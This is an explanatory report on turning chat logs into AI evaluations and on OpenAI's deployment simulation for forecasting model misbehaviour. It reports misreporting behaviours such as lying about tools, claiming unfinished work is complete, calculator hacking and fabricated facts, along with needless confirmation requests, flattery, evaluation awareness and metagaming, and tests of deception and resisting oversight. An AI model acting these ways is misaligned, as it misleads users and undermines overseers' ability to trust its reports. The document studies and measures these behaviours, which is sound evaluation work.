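*DICE* (Shrivastava and Aoyagui, 2025) argues that the people who deploy a model in a particular setting should help to define what its evaluation measures. In one example, a psychiatrist who wants to use a model for preliminary assessments adds tests of whether it prevents harm and whether it agrees too readily with patients. The psychiatrist may know things that the developer doesn't, but also wants shorter waiting lists, and the patients bear most of the risk. Severity ratings should therefore include the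 judgement of people whom a failure would hurt. The developer could collect each group's ratings separately and publish the ranking that results from each, which would show where the order depends on whose values are used.

A small pilot can leave the order just as uncertain. If 2 out of 100 letters contain a serious error, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which gives a priority between about 0.05% and 1.4%. With 20 errors in 1,000 letters, the priority range narrows to roughly 0.25% to 0.6%, and letters probably rank at or above coding.

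Using one severity for a whole cluster can also hide its worst failures. Suppose one coding conversation in 10,000 ends with the assistant deleting data the user can't recover, as with the Excel macro, and that this is 1,000 times as bad as a minor bug. That failure alone has a priority of 25% × 0.01% × 1,000 = 2.5%, ten times that of ordinary coding errors and six times that of the letters. Ranking individual kinds of failure is therefore better than ranking whole clusters.

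## Turning a discovered cluster into a test

A developer can read a cluster of landlord letters to learn what people want, but a test also needs a definition of failure. Suppose experts find two serious errors in a small trial. Sometimes the assistant gives a deadline from the wrong country. At other times the tenant's letter shows that a deadline has already passed, and the assistant corrects the spelling without mentioning the deadline. These errors need separate tests because a new model could easily make one and not the other. The failure to mention a passed deadline is easier to define.

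### Writing the definition

The measurable claim is that *the assistant fails to point out a missed legal deadline*. With a broader label, such as "careless with legal letters", each person would have to decide what counts. This is why Shrivastava and Aoyagui leave bias, fairness and harmlessness out of their general list of things to evaluate. They recommend narrower measures, such as gaps in performance between demographic groups.

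"Overconfidence" describes two of Sheahan's cases, but a prompt that tests for one would hardly test for the other. In one, a user who had felt an earthquake asked where it was centred, and the assistant kept insisting on a different earthquake. In the other, the assistant guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, and they didn't.

The definition also needs rules for what to include, what to exclude and how to treat borderline cases:

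| Rule | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|
| Include | The user asks the assistant to check a letter to a landlord, and the conversation contains a deadline and a date showing that it has passed |
| Exclude | The user already knows the letter is late, or wants only a translation |
| Exclude | The deadline depends on the law of a country the user hasn't named |
| Borderline: failure | The assistant writes "make sure you are within the time limit" but not that the limit has passed |
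| Borderline: not a failure | The assistant mentions the missed deadline only in the last line of a long reply |
| Borderline: count separately | The assistant refuses to help with legal letters |

A suitable letter might be dated 24 March and mention a notice of 3 March that gave the tenant 14 days to object. People without legal training can label a model's replies to it, but the test is narrower because a model could pass without knowing any tenancy law.

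The rule for scoring refusals can affect results a good deal. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of harmful social behaviour, such as flattery or failing to disclose that the assistant is an AI. Its categories came from psychologists, safety practitioners and earlier research, but the researchers searched WildChat for messages that trigger each behaviour, so the later steps are much the same as for a discovered cluster. The benchmark counts a refusal as no violation, which made little difference in the study, where Claude Opus 5.5 refused only three of the 969 messages. But if an assistant refused 30% of requests for landlord letters, the same rule would make it look safer than one that helped everybody.

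### Checking that people agree

Two people who didn't write the definition should then label the same replies separately. To allow for agreement by chance, researchers use Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two people label the same 200 replies. They agree that 12 are failures and 176 are fine, and each marks six failures that the other doesn't. They therefore agree on 188 replies, or 94%. Each marks 9% as failures, so chance alone would give 0.09² + 0.91² = 83.6% agreement, and kappa is 0.63. Of the 24 replies that at least one person called a failure, they agreed on only half. If most of the disputes concern "make sure you are within the time limit", the developer should reword that rule and have both people label new replies.

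Huang and colleagues measured kappa for each category, both between pairs of people and between people and their grader, Claude Opus 4.6. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Between two people | Between people and the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a human life, such as hobbies or a home | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Imitating human speech, such as hesitations | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Unsolicited flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 |
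| All nine categories together | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The combined figures don't show that there are two different problems. Annotators disagreed about what counts as imitating human speech, so that definition probably needs work. They largely agreed about flattery, so the grader seems to be at fault there. Each category had only 20 replies, so these values are rough. The annotators also belonged to the research group, and people outside it might agree less.

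### Checking that the category is new

Once the cluster has a precise definition, the developer should search again for similar tests. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieves existing test items for a use described in ordinary language, so the developer could search for "notice that a deadline in a letter has passed". Searching by benchmark name or label is less reliable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which sorts benchmarks into 18 categories, had to correct some labels because the benchmarks' titles were misleading or ambiguous.

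A test can also duplicate another without sharing any of its wording. Psychologists check for this by comparing scores, which should be similar for two tests of the same thing (*convergent validity*) but not for tests of different things (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, models that expressed emotions also tended to present themselves as a replacement for human relationships. The correlation across models was 0.93, so ranking the models by either category would give nearly the same order. Deference and flattery, which many people would call the same fault, had a correlation of only 0.58.

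A high correlation doesn't prove that two categories are the same, because newer models may be better at both. Suppose models' scores on warning tenants about deadlines closely follow their scores on finding dates in long documents. The developer could test each model on both tasks using the same letters. If models often find the date but don't warn the tenant, the new category measures something the existing test doesn't. If they fail only when they overlook the date, the existing test is probably enough.

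### Where the test items come from

To build the test, a developer can use real prompts, have a model write synthetic ones from the cluster's description, or use conversation prefixes, which are stored conversations cut off after a user's message.

| | Real prompts from consenting users | Synthetic prompts | Stored conversation prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, but only for the kind of people who consent | Varies, and often too tidy | Highest, because the earlier turns are included |
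| Privacy | Someone must remove identifying details | Good, if the description reveals nothing private | Poor, so access must be restricted |
| Can the developer publish the test? | Yes, if the consent covers it | Yes | Usually not |
| Risk that models train on it | High after publication, and sometimes before | High after publication, but replacements are cheap | Low for outsiders, but the developer may train on the same log |

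Synthetic conversations often need editing. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) used real logs as a model for artificial dialogues, to avoid leaking users' data. The dialogues were too well organised, so experts rewrote the users' messages. A synthetic tenant might likewise give the notice date and the deadline in neighbouring sentences, when a real one mentions the date in passing three paragraphs before the deadline.

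*EUDAIMONIA* contains 322 real messages and 647 that models rewrote from other real messages to make violations more likely. When seven people compared pairs of real and rewritten messages, they identified the real one 29% of the time. People who couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time, so these seven probably did notice a difference and thought the rewrites seemed more human. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that the rewrites are indistinguishable from real messages.

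The two sets of messages ranked 26 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but some comparisons depended on the source. GPT-4o did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on real messages, violating 34.8% of checks against 36.8%, but much worse on rewritten ones, violating 42.2% against 28.1%. The topics also differed, with small talk dominating the real messages and personal development the rewritten ones. A developer who writes synthetic landlord letters should therefore run several models on a few hundred real letters too and check whether the results match.

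When the researchers paraphrased 18 real messages without changing their meaning, the grader's verdict changed in 21.9% of comparisons. Testing several phrasings of each message would give a more reliable result than testing one.

Publishing real material takes more work. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built *RealClawBench*, a public benchmark, from the sessions of employees using OpenClaw, an AI agent for tasks such as editing files and running commands. They replaced private names and paths, had people review every task, and rejected any they couldn't make safe without changing its meaning. Cases that include conversation history can sometimes be published too. *MMShopBench* (2026) has 289 cases from a shopping assistant's logs, each with the conversation up to the turn being tested.

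Huang and colleagues keep 229 longer conversations and their labels private to guard against models that have learned the public items. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the public release, had the lowest violation rates on both the public and private sets. Their low rates on the private set are fairly good evidence that they hadn't just learned the published messages. However, the private set also comes from WildChat, so models could have trained on its conversations, though not on the labels.

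For the landlord letters, it makes sense to measure the failure with private prefixes and publish a synthetic version that outsiders can run.

### Correcting the grader's errors

Even a good grader can badly distort the measured rate of a rare failure. Its *sensitivity* is another name for recall, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the assistant misses the deadline in 2% of 10,000 replies, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

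- Of the 200 failures, it flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 acceptable replies, it wrongly flags 196.

It flags 376 replies, or 3.76%, which is nearly twice the true rate. Only 180 of the 376 flags (48%) are right. If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can recover the true prevalence:

**prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here the corrected failure rate is (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 2%. The numerator subtracts the 2% of replies that the grader would flag even if every reply were acceptable. The denominator is the difference between the chance that the grader flags a failure (90%) and the chance that it flags an acceptable reply (2%).

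The correction fixes the total but can't show which flags are wrong. That becomes a serious problem as failures get rarer, because there are more acceptable replies to flag by mistake:

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Flags that are right | Specificity needed for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% | 90% |
| 2% | 3.76% | 48% | 98.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 4% | 99.91% |
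| 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.4% | 99.991% |

At 0.01%, someone would have to read more than 200 flagged replies to find one failure. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely help.

The developer also has to measure specificity precisely. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 500 replies that people labeled acceptable, its specificity is about 98%, but could plausibly be from 96.4% to 99.0%. With 3.76% of replies flagged, the corrected prevalence could then be as low as 0.1% or as high as 3%. With 100 false flags among 5,000 acceptable replies, the prevalence range narrows to about 1.5% to 2.4%. The labeled replies should be ordinary ones from the log, because a grader may make more mistakes on examples chosen for being difficult.

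*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses three models to judge whether a reply meets each requirement and takes the majority verdict. If three graders like the one above made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would have 99.9% specificity and 97% sensitivity, and about 94% of its flags would be right. Models often misread the same replies, so the actual gain would be smaller. A second grader that checks only the flagged replies, and must quote the deadline and the date, might do as well for less money.

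Comparing models is easier than estimating prevalence. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same replies with graders from three companies, the rankings barely changed, but the rates changed a lot, ranging from 28.5% to 41.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Similarly, the three graders in *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) largely agreed on the order of nine models on scientific tasks, but not on how many of the models did acceptable work.

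Rankings can still be unfair if a grader favours some models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded every model more leniently than GPT-5.4 did, and the difference was about 5.6 percentage points larger for Anthropic's models than for the rest. Part of that extra difference arose because the two graders differ more on models with few violations, whoever made them. The developer should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it compares.

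### How real prompts became benchmarks

Two projects from 2024 established most of the methods for building a benchmark from logs. Both were designed to rank models as people would, and both compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) drew on WildChat. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BenchBuilder, an automatic system used to make Arena-Hard-Auto from Chatbot Arena's prompts.

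| | WildBench | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | About a million conversations | 200,000 prompts |
| Removed first | Non-English, toxic, near-duplicate, very short and very long requests, and conversations of more than five turns | Non-English, duplicate and multi-turn prompts |
| Difficulty rule | Drop tasks that three models all rate easy or very easy | Drop prompts with fewer than six of seven qualities, and topics averaging below five |
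| Final selection | 1,024 tasks, sampled to keep a natural mix and then reviewed by people | 500 prompts, two from each of 250 topics |
| Scoring | A model uses a checklist of 5–10 questions for each task | A model compares each answer with a baseline model's |
| Match with Chatbot Arena | Correlation of up to 0.98 for the six best models | Correlation of 0.93 for 20 models |

BenchBuilder labels prompts for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. To check the labels, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's output on 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other models, and found 85.6% agreement. People did not label the prompts, so the models' labels could all be wrong in the same way.

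WildBench's checklists are the more useful idea for a new category. A checklist for a landlord letter could ask, "Does the reply state that the 14-day limit has passed?" Lin and colleagues report that checklists raised the correlation with human votes from 0.905 to 0.925, a small gain.

More recent benchmarks are designed to preserve the mix of real use. Lv and colleagues sampled sessions before filtering for quality, so that the filters wouldn't change which sessions counted as typical. They also set a minimum number of tasks for rare categories, and can weight each category's score by its share of real sessions. The final 281 tasks stayed close to the original mix in type of task, number of turns and use of tools. But every task needs a program that can check the result, so they removed any that call for subjective judgement. For example, a program could check whether a reply mentions a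 date, but not whether a tenant would understand the warning.

Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company whose users supplied the requests, avoided this by using first messages word for word, with their attachments, and leaving the judgement to models. They drew 200 sessions at random and dropped the 22 that at least one of the nine models did not complete, sometimes because it refused. Dropping these sessions keeps the comparison fair but makes the benchmark useless for studying refusals. *MMShopBench* kept only two of its five types of request, both for finding a product. It dropped requests with an ambiguous purpose, where an assistant may need to ask a question first.

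### What choosing hard prompts changes

Hard prompts are better for telling models apart. Li and colleagues used BenchBuilder to select prompts from WildChat and compared them with 250 random WildChat prompts. Model rankings from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with human voters' rankings, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts.

The selection also changes which subjects the test covers. Lin and colleagues report that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts. A request to check a landlord letter needs domain knowledge and accuracy and has a practical use, but it is not very creative or complex, so it would probably score four or five, below the cut-off of six.

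WildBench's rule could also exclude the letters that matter most. A model that overlooks the missed deadline detects only the spelling mistakes and rates the task easy. If all three models do this, the rule removes the letter because of the same oversight that would make them fail on it.

Even within one category, hard items can give the wrong answer about which model is safer. In this invented example, 10% of landlord letters are hard:

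| | Failures on hard letters | Failures on easy letters | Failures on all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Model B | 15% | 3% | 4.2% |

Model B scores higher on a benchmark of hard letters but fails more tenants overall. A developer who needs hard letters to tell models apart should also keep a random sample to estimate the failure rate users experience.

Choosing items on which earlier models failed has a similar effect. *EUDAIMONIA* includes a check only if ChatGPT's original reply or one of three older models broke the rule, so its violation rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary conversations. Those three models had a violation rate of 53.8%, compared with 45.1% for the others, partly because their own failures helped determine which checks were included.

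Preferring tests that separate models can also hide weaknesses that most models share. In *EUDAIMONIA*, most models did badly at disclosing that they are AI, and their scores were closer together than on any other behaviour. A developer that kept only tests with a wide spread of scores might drop this one, although almost every model needs to improve on it.

### Accepting, revising and retiring a category

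There is no standard threshold for adding a category to a test suite. For missed deadlines, a developer could reasonably require that:

1. The cases come from many unrelated users and from more than one month.
2. Two people who didn't write the definition reach a kappa of at least 0.7 on new replies, and agree on most of the failures.
3. No existing test finds the same failures.
4. At the expected prevalence, most of the grader's flags are right.
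5. Real and synthetic items put models in roughly the same order.

A very harmful failure may deserve a test before it meets the first condition. The other conditions are harder to waive, because without them nobody can tell what the score means.

Once the test is in use, the developer should freeze and number each version. For every release, Lv and colleagues record the dates of the logs, the filters and how the mix of use has changed. When they applied the same procedure to later sessions, they obtained 34 new tasks, and the mix had changed only slightly. If the developer changes the items, running a few models on both versions will show how much of any change in score comes from the new items.

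The missed-deadlines test would need revision if tenants began uploading photos of notices instead of typing the dates, or if people started to disagree about new kinds of reply. A related test of tenancy law would need a new answer key whenever the law changed.

Falling use is a weaker reason to retire a category, because tenants may have stopped asking after getting bad answers. Huang and colleagues dropped one planned behaviour, where the assistant suggests unprompted that the user move to another communication channel, because they found no cases in WildChat. They searched only ChatGPT's replies to opening messages, so searching again would be sensible when assistants gain new ways to contact people.

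If every model passes, the test no longer helps rank them, but a later model could still get worse. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower overall violation rate than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it is an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher. A developer could keep 50 landlord letters as a routine check before each release and retire the rest. If the true failure rate returned to 10%, the check would produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time. If it returned to 2%, the check would produce no failures about 36% of the time, so the developer should still check the log occasionally for missed deadlines.

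## Replaying past conversations to test a new model

Before releasing a new model, a developer can give it the messages that users sent to the current one and check its replies for mistakes of any kind. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. A test for missed deadlines, by contrast, would not show that the new model has started making some other mistake with landlord letters. Williams and colleagues tried deployment simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

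### The five steps

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Have other models audit the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader prompt for each one, and count the replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
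5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a tenant asked GPT-5.2 to check a letter. The conversation prefix ends with the tenant's message, so GPT-5.4 answers it without seeing GPT-5.2's reply to it. Any earlier messages between the tenant and GPT-5.2 stay in the prefix. GPT-5.4 writes only one reply, so the replay can't show how it would respond if the tenant objected. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

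The list had 20 categories, of which eleven were types of content OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools, claiming to have finished work that isn't finished, and "fabricated facts", where a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. An honest mistake about a legal deadline fits none of them. OpenAI points out that the method could measure any property of a model's replies, but someone still has to write a grader for each one.

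The logs held about 200,000 conversations each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers used each model's conversations to forecast its successor's rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

### How the forecasts turned out

This selection of GPT-5.4 forecasts gives cases per 100,000 replies:

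| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately. The rate tripled, and a developer who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed the increase. For fabricated facts and calculator hacking, that assumption would have been more accurate than the simulation.

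Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers nine of the categories, all disallowed content. Across the three releases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test could not detect a change.

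The simulation's 12 out of 13 on large changes is impressive, but nobody knows before release which changes will be large. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation had a more modest lead, with 20 right against 16 for the difficult prompts.

The researchers had registered a harder test in advance, which was whether the simulation would beat the guess that every rate stays the same. They scored each forecast with this formula, where *p* is the forecast share of replies and *q* the real share:

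**score = −[*q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)]**

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If chance alone decided which forecast did better in each category, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66). The test therefore gave no evidence that the simulation forecasts better than "no change".

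Three categories largely decided the result, because the formula multiplies by *q* and common behaviours therefore dominate the average. With scores multiplied by 100,000 for readability, the simulation did worse than "no change" by 100 on fabricated facts and by 57 on calculator hacking, but better by 97 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together favoured "no change" by about 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later acknowledged that the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision. Without that category the simulation would have come out ahead, but dropping it after seeing the result would be cherry-picking. The fairest reading is that 20 categories and one release were too few to settle the question.

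The forecasts look better when judged by their correlation with the real rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts. Much of that correlation comes from some behaviours always being far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change". The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

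Williams and colleagues report in an appendix that they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real rates the next day. They later found two mistakes. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and the other, a copying error, had made "no change" look worse.

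| Version of the analysis | *p* against "no change" | *p* against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, fixed before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections weakened the researchers' case for their method, which is a reason to trust their account. They also say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* both present the comparison for large changes and leave out the failed test. The Decoder's article says the method "held up".

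### The largest error

In calculator hacking, a model passes off arithmetic in its browser tool as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 700,000 replies, that means 246 cases instead of 12. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, when the rate had more than tripled. A developer who believed the forecast might have stopped working on the problem.

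A forecast like this can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own post-release conversations. The users' requests are the same in both cases, so they can't explain a difference between the replayed rate and the real one.

The replay was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two sources of error multiply, so the replay must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. That is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can repair its software more easily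 than it can predict what users will ask next.

Developers can also cancel out some of the error by replaying the old model. Suppose the old model misses a deadline in 20 of every 100,000 real replies, but in only 10 per 100,000 when it answers its own prefixes again, and the new model misses one in 15 per 100,000 in the replay. The replay seems to halve the true rate, so a better forecast for the new model is 20 × 15/10 = 30 per 100,000, a 50% increase. Comparing the new model's replay rate of 15 with the old model's real rate of 20 would instead suggest an improvement. For this reason, OpenAI compared one simulation with another for GPT-5.6. The correction fails if the replay distorts the two models differently, for example because only the new one relies heavily on a tool that works poorly in the replay.

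### Whether the audit can discover anything

Calculator hacking is also the only real case available for testing discovery. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so an analyst reading GPT-5's conversations would not have found it. Replaying those conversations did reveal it, because GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour when it answered prefixes taken from them. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have caught it before release.

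The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The audit might well have missed a fault that occurs 100 times less often.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. This fits the researchers' prediction that no unknown kind would exceed their detection limit of about 0.003%. But that limit holds only if the audit is reliable, and catching calculator hacking once isn't enough to show that it is.

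A better test would be to remove a known category, such as needless confirmation, from the list and see whether auditors who don't know about it report it as new. The nine misalignment categories had real rates for GPT-5.4 ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so repeating the test for each one would show roughly how common a behaviour has to be before auditors notice it.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

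A model may behave differently with users than it does when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, in GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model complete conversations and had it classify each as real use or a test. They also used monitors to check the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

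| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests, none of the ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector flagged replayed conversations as tests almost as rarely as real ones. This is unsurprising, since users wrote the replayed conversations too, but it confirms that the new reply doesn't reveal the replay. Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

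The contrast with traditional evaluations depends partly on which ones the researchers chose. These included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, which the detector recognised from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI notes that many of its other evaluations already use prompts from real traffic and don't have this problem. A test made from real landlord letters would probably also be hard to recognise.

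Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't work nearly as well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) told models this in their standing instructions, and they still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15–55%. The wording of the prompts seems to have affected them more than the instruction did.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and misinforming it about what was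 measured changed the rate in the other direction.

For instance, a model that mistakes a warning for part of a puzzle may try to get round it, and the test then makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Such a test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use. But the score is a poor forecast of how often users will encounter the behaviour. Replaying real conversations is meant to provide that forecast.

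### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with 100,000 WildChat conversations. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a first look but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

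Sheahan and Carroll extended the WildChat experiment in a companion post. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at close to the real rate, although people wrote those prompts more than a year before the model existed. An outside group could therefore have found the behaviour without private data, if it had thought to look at how the model used its browser.

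A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but an outside group usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The figures differ because the post includes two more models, o3 and GPT-5. Its list of categories is also slightly different. In both versions the average increase was small, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as certain.

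WildChat did much worse on six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, because six of the eight misalignment categories are in the agentic group and would have pulled the average far higher. A few enormous errors probably explain it. Either way, WildChat is a poor basis for an outsider to estimate how often an agent will misreport its work.

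Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

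This is odd, because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday exchanges. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a model's general tendency to behave well, which carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious ones. They don't know which is right. If the agreement disappeared when Petri's scores were recalculated from only the most serious failures, the second explanation would be more likely.

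An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't remove the concern. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### Replaying conversations that use tools

A chat prefix contains nearly everything a model needs to write its reply, but an agent's task also depends on files, websites and other programs, which change. Suppose a tenant asked an agent in March to search their computer for a notice from the landlord and draft an answer. By June the tenant may have moved or deleted the notice, so a new model that repeats the search may get a different result. Letting an unreleased model search the tenant's real computer would also be dangerous, because it could delete the files it was supposed to read.

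Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, this *tool simulator* writes the response that the command would probably have produced. They tested it on coding jobs by OpenAI employees, for which they could recover the state of the code, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- It could read the original job, so an identical command could get an identical result, including temporary faults such as a lost connection.
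- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it.
- It could look up how the same tools had responded in other jobs.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

A GPT-5.4-based judge then received a real and a simulated continuation of the same job and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

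This result is strong, but it depends on the judge. A more capable judge might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, and in later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won about 42% of the time. A convincing simulation can still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI checked for this by replaying GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 itself, and the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

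The simulator is least reliable when the new model does something the old one didn't. If GPT-5.4 looked only in the tenant's documents folder and its successor opens their email, the original job has no record of what the emails contained, so the simulator has to invent them. New kinds of misbehaviour often begin with an action that the previous model never took, so the simulator may be least reliable in the cases that matter most for discovering them.

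### Later releases

The published follow-ups come from OpenAI, and no outside group appears to have repeated the forecasting experiment. Outsiders can't repeat it in full without private logs from before and after a release.

OpenAI's record on the fifth step, checking forecasts after release, has been disappointing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations and published the estimated rates. By July 2026, the company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the actual rates. It says checking will be a priority in future. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of each version of the simulation until it has measured the actual rates.

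The July system card forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but that sexual content will rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI tested the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These results are good, but they measure only the quality of the replay and don't account for users changing what they ask. OpenAI also used a lenient threshold for significance, which would produce about two false alarms across 20 categories even if nothing had changed.

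The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. This is reassuring only if the repaired replay software can reproduce the behaviour in a model known to have it, because the earlier version missed most of it in GPT-5.4. OpenAI could check by replaying GPT-5.4 with the repaired software.

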